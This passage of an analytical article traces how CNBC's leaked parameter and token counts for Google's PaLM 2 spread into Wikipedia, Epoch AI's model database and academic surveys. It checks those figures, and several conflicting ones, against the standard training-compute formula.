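Calculation can expose figures that contradict Google's claims, but it can't show that consistent figures are true, because many pairs of figures would fit. A model with 250 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens would satisfy the claims, as would one with 400 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. Figures from an early plan for PaLM 2 that Google later changed would probably fit too, because its engineers would have chosen them with the same aims. Someone inventing figures for a "compute-optimal" model might well have picked a ratio closer to 20 tokens per parameter, so the reported ratio of 10.6 counts slightly against invention.

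## How the figures spread through databases, encyclopedias and papers

Nobody outside Google could verify CNBC's figures, but they began appearing in reference works within days. Only some of these works kept the warning that the numbers came from a leak.

### A newsletter and two Wikipedia pages

In The Memo's *Special Edition* (2023) on PaLM 2, the AI commentator Alan Thompson called both figures "confirmed by CNBC". The edition is dated 11 May 2023, five days before CNBC's article, so Thompson must have added the figures later. He had already published his own estimate of the PaLM 2 dataset, so by "confirmed" he may have meant only that a press report could now replace that estimate.

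Thompson also calculated that PaLM 2 was about 34% of the size of GPT-4, which he took to have a trillion parameters. OpenAI had not published that number either. Mabokela, Schlippe and Wölfel (2025), in *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges*, cite a later outside estimate of about 1.8 trillion, which would lower the share to 19%.

Wikipedia's article on PaLM uses more careful wording. It says that PaLM 2 "is reported to be" a model of 340 billion parameters trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, and cites CNBC in a footnote. According to the footnote, an editor consulted the story on 18 May 2023, two days after CNBC published it.

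Wikipedia's list of large language models omits the caveat and gives figures for PaLM 2 of 340 billion parameters, 3.6 trillion tokens and 85,000 petaFLOP-days of training compute. Only the references at the foot of the page, which include CNBC's article, show where the numbers came from. For GPT-4, Claude 2 and Jurassic-2, also from 2023, the list has "Unknown" under both size and training data. Its editors evidently trusted CNBC's leak more than the estimates for GPT-4, but each cell has room for only a number or "Unknown", so readers can't see that the editors may have only partly trusted a figure.

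The training compute figure of 85,000 petaFLOP-days was calculated from the two leaked figures CNBC reported, using the usual rule of 6 × parameters × training tokens. A petaFLOP-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so 85,000 of them make 7.344 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is exactly 6 × 340 billion × 3.6 trillion. The same column lists 440,000 petaFLOP-days for Llama 3.1, which corresponds to a total that Meta published itself, but the column doesn't show which figures are official and which are derived from a leak.

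The list gives the first PaLM 768 billion training tokens instead of 780 billion, although the training compute listed beside it matches 780 billion. Its LaMDA entry is more accurate than CNBC's report because it correctly labels the 1.56 trillion as words.

### Epoch AI's database entry

The research group Epoch AI gives more detail on the origin of the figures in the PaLM 2 entry of its public database of AI models. In a copy of the table that includes models up to at least January 2025, Epoch quotes Google's statement that it was withholding the model's size, then says the parameter count "was leaked to CNBC" and links to the article. For training compute, it quotes "Not reported" from Google's model card and calculates 7.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP from CNBC's figures.

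The dataset's size appears as 2.7 trillion words, a figure not in CNBC's article. Epoch AI's staff got it by converting 3.6 trillion tokens at 0.75 words per token. Thompson used the same rate when he described PaLM 2's input limit of 8,192 tokens as about 6,144 words. The rate is rough for a multilingual model. LaMDA's corpus, which was mostly English, had only about 0.56 words per token, and at that rate 3.6 trillion tokens would be 2.0 trillion words.

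The conversion could mislead anyone who downloads the table without reading the notes. Applying the 6ND rule to the dataset column gives 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than the compute in the same row, and the tokens-per-parameter ratio would seem to be 7.9 instead of 10.6. The column also mixes units. The 15 trillion listed for Llama 3 70B is a token count, so comparing it directly with PaLM 2's 2.7 trillion exaggerates the gap in training data between the two models.

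Epoch AI rates the PaLM 2 entry "Likely", which sounds like a judgement that the leak is probably genuine. The rating actually describes a margin of error. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how its staff fill in the database, each level stands for a 90% confidence interval:

- "Confident" means within a factor of about 3.
- "Likely" means within a factor of 10.
- "Speculative" means within a factor of about 31.

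A single rating covers parameters, dataset size and training compute, and it describes the most uncertain of the three. If that is compute, "Likely" puts PaLM 2 between 7.3 × 10²³ and 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This range easily includes both of Finnveden's bounds, as well as the result if 3.6 trillion were a count of words. Google's own claims imply a higher minimum of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate because Epoch's staff had only secondhand reports to work out roughly how long OpenAI had trained the model and on what hardware. The PaLM 2 figures are also secondhand, and the rating scale has no separate category for leaks. PaLM 2 probably got a better rating because its leaked figures are the two numbers the 6ND rule requires, parameters and training tokens, so the calculation needs fewer assumptions.

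Several models close to PaLM 2 in estimated compute show how different the evidence behind similar numbers can be:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco's Metabrain | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and "data points" from a news article | Likely |
| Reka Core | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | Approximate number of chips, assumed training time | Speculative |
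| Llama 3 70B | 7.86 × 10²⁴ | Published size, token count and chip hours | Confident |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.36 × 10²⁴ | Benchmark scores | Speculative |
| PaLM 2 | 7.34 × 10²⁴ | CNBC's two figures | Likely |

The training compute estimates for GPT-4o mini and PaLM 2 differ by only 0.3%, which is a coincidence. The interval for GPT-4o mini runs from 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 2.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Estimates are uncertain even when a model's details are published. For Llama 3 70B, the 6ND rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and chip hours give 9.8 × 10²⁴, so Epoch AI's staff took the geometric mean. The third digit in PaLM 2's estimate of 7.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore means very little.

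The derived compute figure can also look like a second source. Wikipedia's 85,000 petaFLOP-days, Epoch AI's 7.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the value Finnveden used in his forecasts agree because all three are calculated from CNBC's parameter and token counts. A researcher who divided Epoch AI's figure by 6 and by 3.6 trillion tokens would get 340 billion parameters and might take this as support for CNBC's report, but the division only reverses the original multiplication.

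### Research papers that state the figures as fact

Epoch AI mentions the leak in its notes, but many academic surveys have no notes column. *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) lists PaLM 2 at 340 billion parameters without qualification, in the same column as sizes that developers published themselves.

*Large Language Models for Computer-Aided Design*, a 2025 survey revised in 2026, gives both of CNBC's figures as fact, once in the text and once in a table. It cites Google's technical report for them, but Google said in that report that it was withholding the size, so readers who check the citation won't find the number. This is a worse mistake than leaving out the word "reported", because it makes leaked figures look like an official disclosure.

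The paper's table has dashes for the sizes of GPT-4, Gemini and the Claude models, so the PaLM 2 figures may have been included in the belief that Google had published them. Some other numbers in the table are also doubtful. It lists GPT-4o at 200 billion parameters, but OpenAI has not published a count for that model, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). It also lists Inflection-2.5 at 2.5 billion, which looks like the version number copied into the wrong column.

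### Papers with other figures

Mabokela and colleagues give a very different size for PaLM 2, 1.1 trillion parameters. This can't be right if PaLM 2 is smaller than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, as Google says. They describe GPT-4's size as an estimate, but not PaLM 2's.

The researchers tested how well five language models could classify South African social media posts as positive, negative or neutral. PaLM 2 came second with an error rate of 9.2%, compared with 8.2% for GPT-4 and 11.5% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The researchers used Bison, the second-largest of the four PaLM 2 sizes, and Google has not published a parameter count under that name. Even a correct figure for the largest model would not have described the one they tested, so a reader who attributes PaLM 2's lead over Llama 2 to a model nearly 16 times as large may be mistaken.

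The opposite error appears in a large and frequently updated reference work. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Large Language Models*, list PaLM 2 at 16 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. The entry is still there in the eighteenth version, of March 2026. By the 6ND rule these figures amount to:

6 × (16 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) = 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

The table compares this with the figures Wei and colleagues give for the smallest and largest versions of the first PaLM and with CNBC's figures for PaLM 2.

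| Model and source | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, Zhao and colleagues | 16 billion | 100 billion | 9.6 × 10²¹ |
| Smallest PaLM, Wei and colleagues | 8 billion | 780 billion | 3.7 × 10²² |
| Largest PaLM, Wei and colleagues | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| PaLM 2, CNBC | 340 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.3 × 10²⁴ |

A model with the survey's figures would have used about a quarter of the training compute of the smallest PaLM and less than 0.5% of the compute of the largest. Google claimed that PaLM 2-L took more compute than the largest PaLM, so the figures can't describe PaLM 2-L. A 16-billion-parameter model would have needed more than 26 trillion tokens to use that much compute. The figures also don't fit a smaller member of the family very well. Google trained even the 8-billion-parameter PaLM on 780 billion tokens, and it is hard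 to see why it would have trained a 16-billion-parameter successor on only an eighth as many.

The survey's figures more likely come from the small-scale research that Google did before training the final models. Researchers usually run scaling experiments at round amounts of compute, and the figures multiply to within 4% of 10²² FLOP, so they may describe one of Google's test models. Zhao and colleagues' table included only models with a public technical paper. If they took their numbers from Google's report, in which the company withheld the real size, they could have mistaken a test model for the finished one.

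The survey's figures are therefore poor evidence against CNBC's. They do show that a wrong number can remain in a frequently revised reference work for years, so the persistence of the 340 billion figure is weak evidence that it is accurate.

### Papers that leave the size blank

Some researchers did not rely on the leaked figure. In *A Reality check of the benefits of LLM in business*, Cheung (2024) writes that Google has not publicly disclosed the exact number of parameters in PaLM 2, which remained true even after the leak. Cheung was comparing how useful four language models were for business tasks and did not need the number.

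*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* makes this a general rule. Parameter counts that the developers of closed models have not officially disclosed are left out "rather than guessed". The rule would have prevented most of the errors above, but it treats a leak like a guess. A figure that a reporter read in a company's internal documents is better evidence than one that an outsider made up. Wikipedia's "is reported to be", with its footnote, gives readers more information than a blank and is no less accurate.

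### Estimates from benchmark scores

Outsiders could calculate PaLM 2's training compute directly from CNBC's two figures. When a model's size and token count are both unknown, they have to estimate its compute in other ways, as Epoch AI's staff did for GPT-4o mini using benchmark scores.

To estimate a model's unknown training compute from its benchmark scores, researchers at Epoch AI fit S-shaped curves to the scores of models whose compute is known. The method resembles the one Finnveden tried on PaLM 2.

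The result is the compute that the known models would have needed, so it is too high for a model trained more efficiently. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency. For leading models of 2024, it used only models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family, or better. This helps only if outsiders can tell how efficient the unknown model is. Epoch AI also advises researchers to leave such estimates out of any study of how scores depend on compute, because the estimates were derived from scores.

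Outsiders who estimate from hardware have to assume how many chips a developer used, and for how long, if they don't know. They will overestimate the total if the real training run was smaller or shorter than assumed.

CNBC's figures for PaLM 2 depend on neither method. The 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP figure comes from multiplying a reported size by a reported token count, so the model's scores don't affect it.
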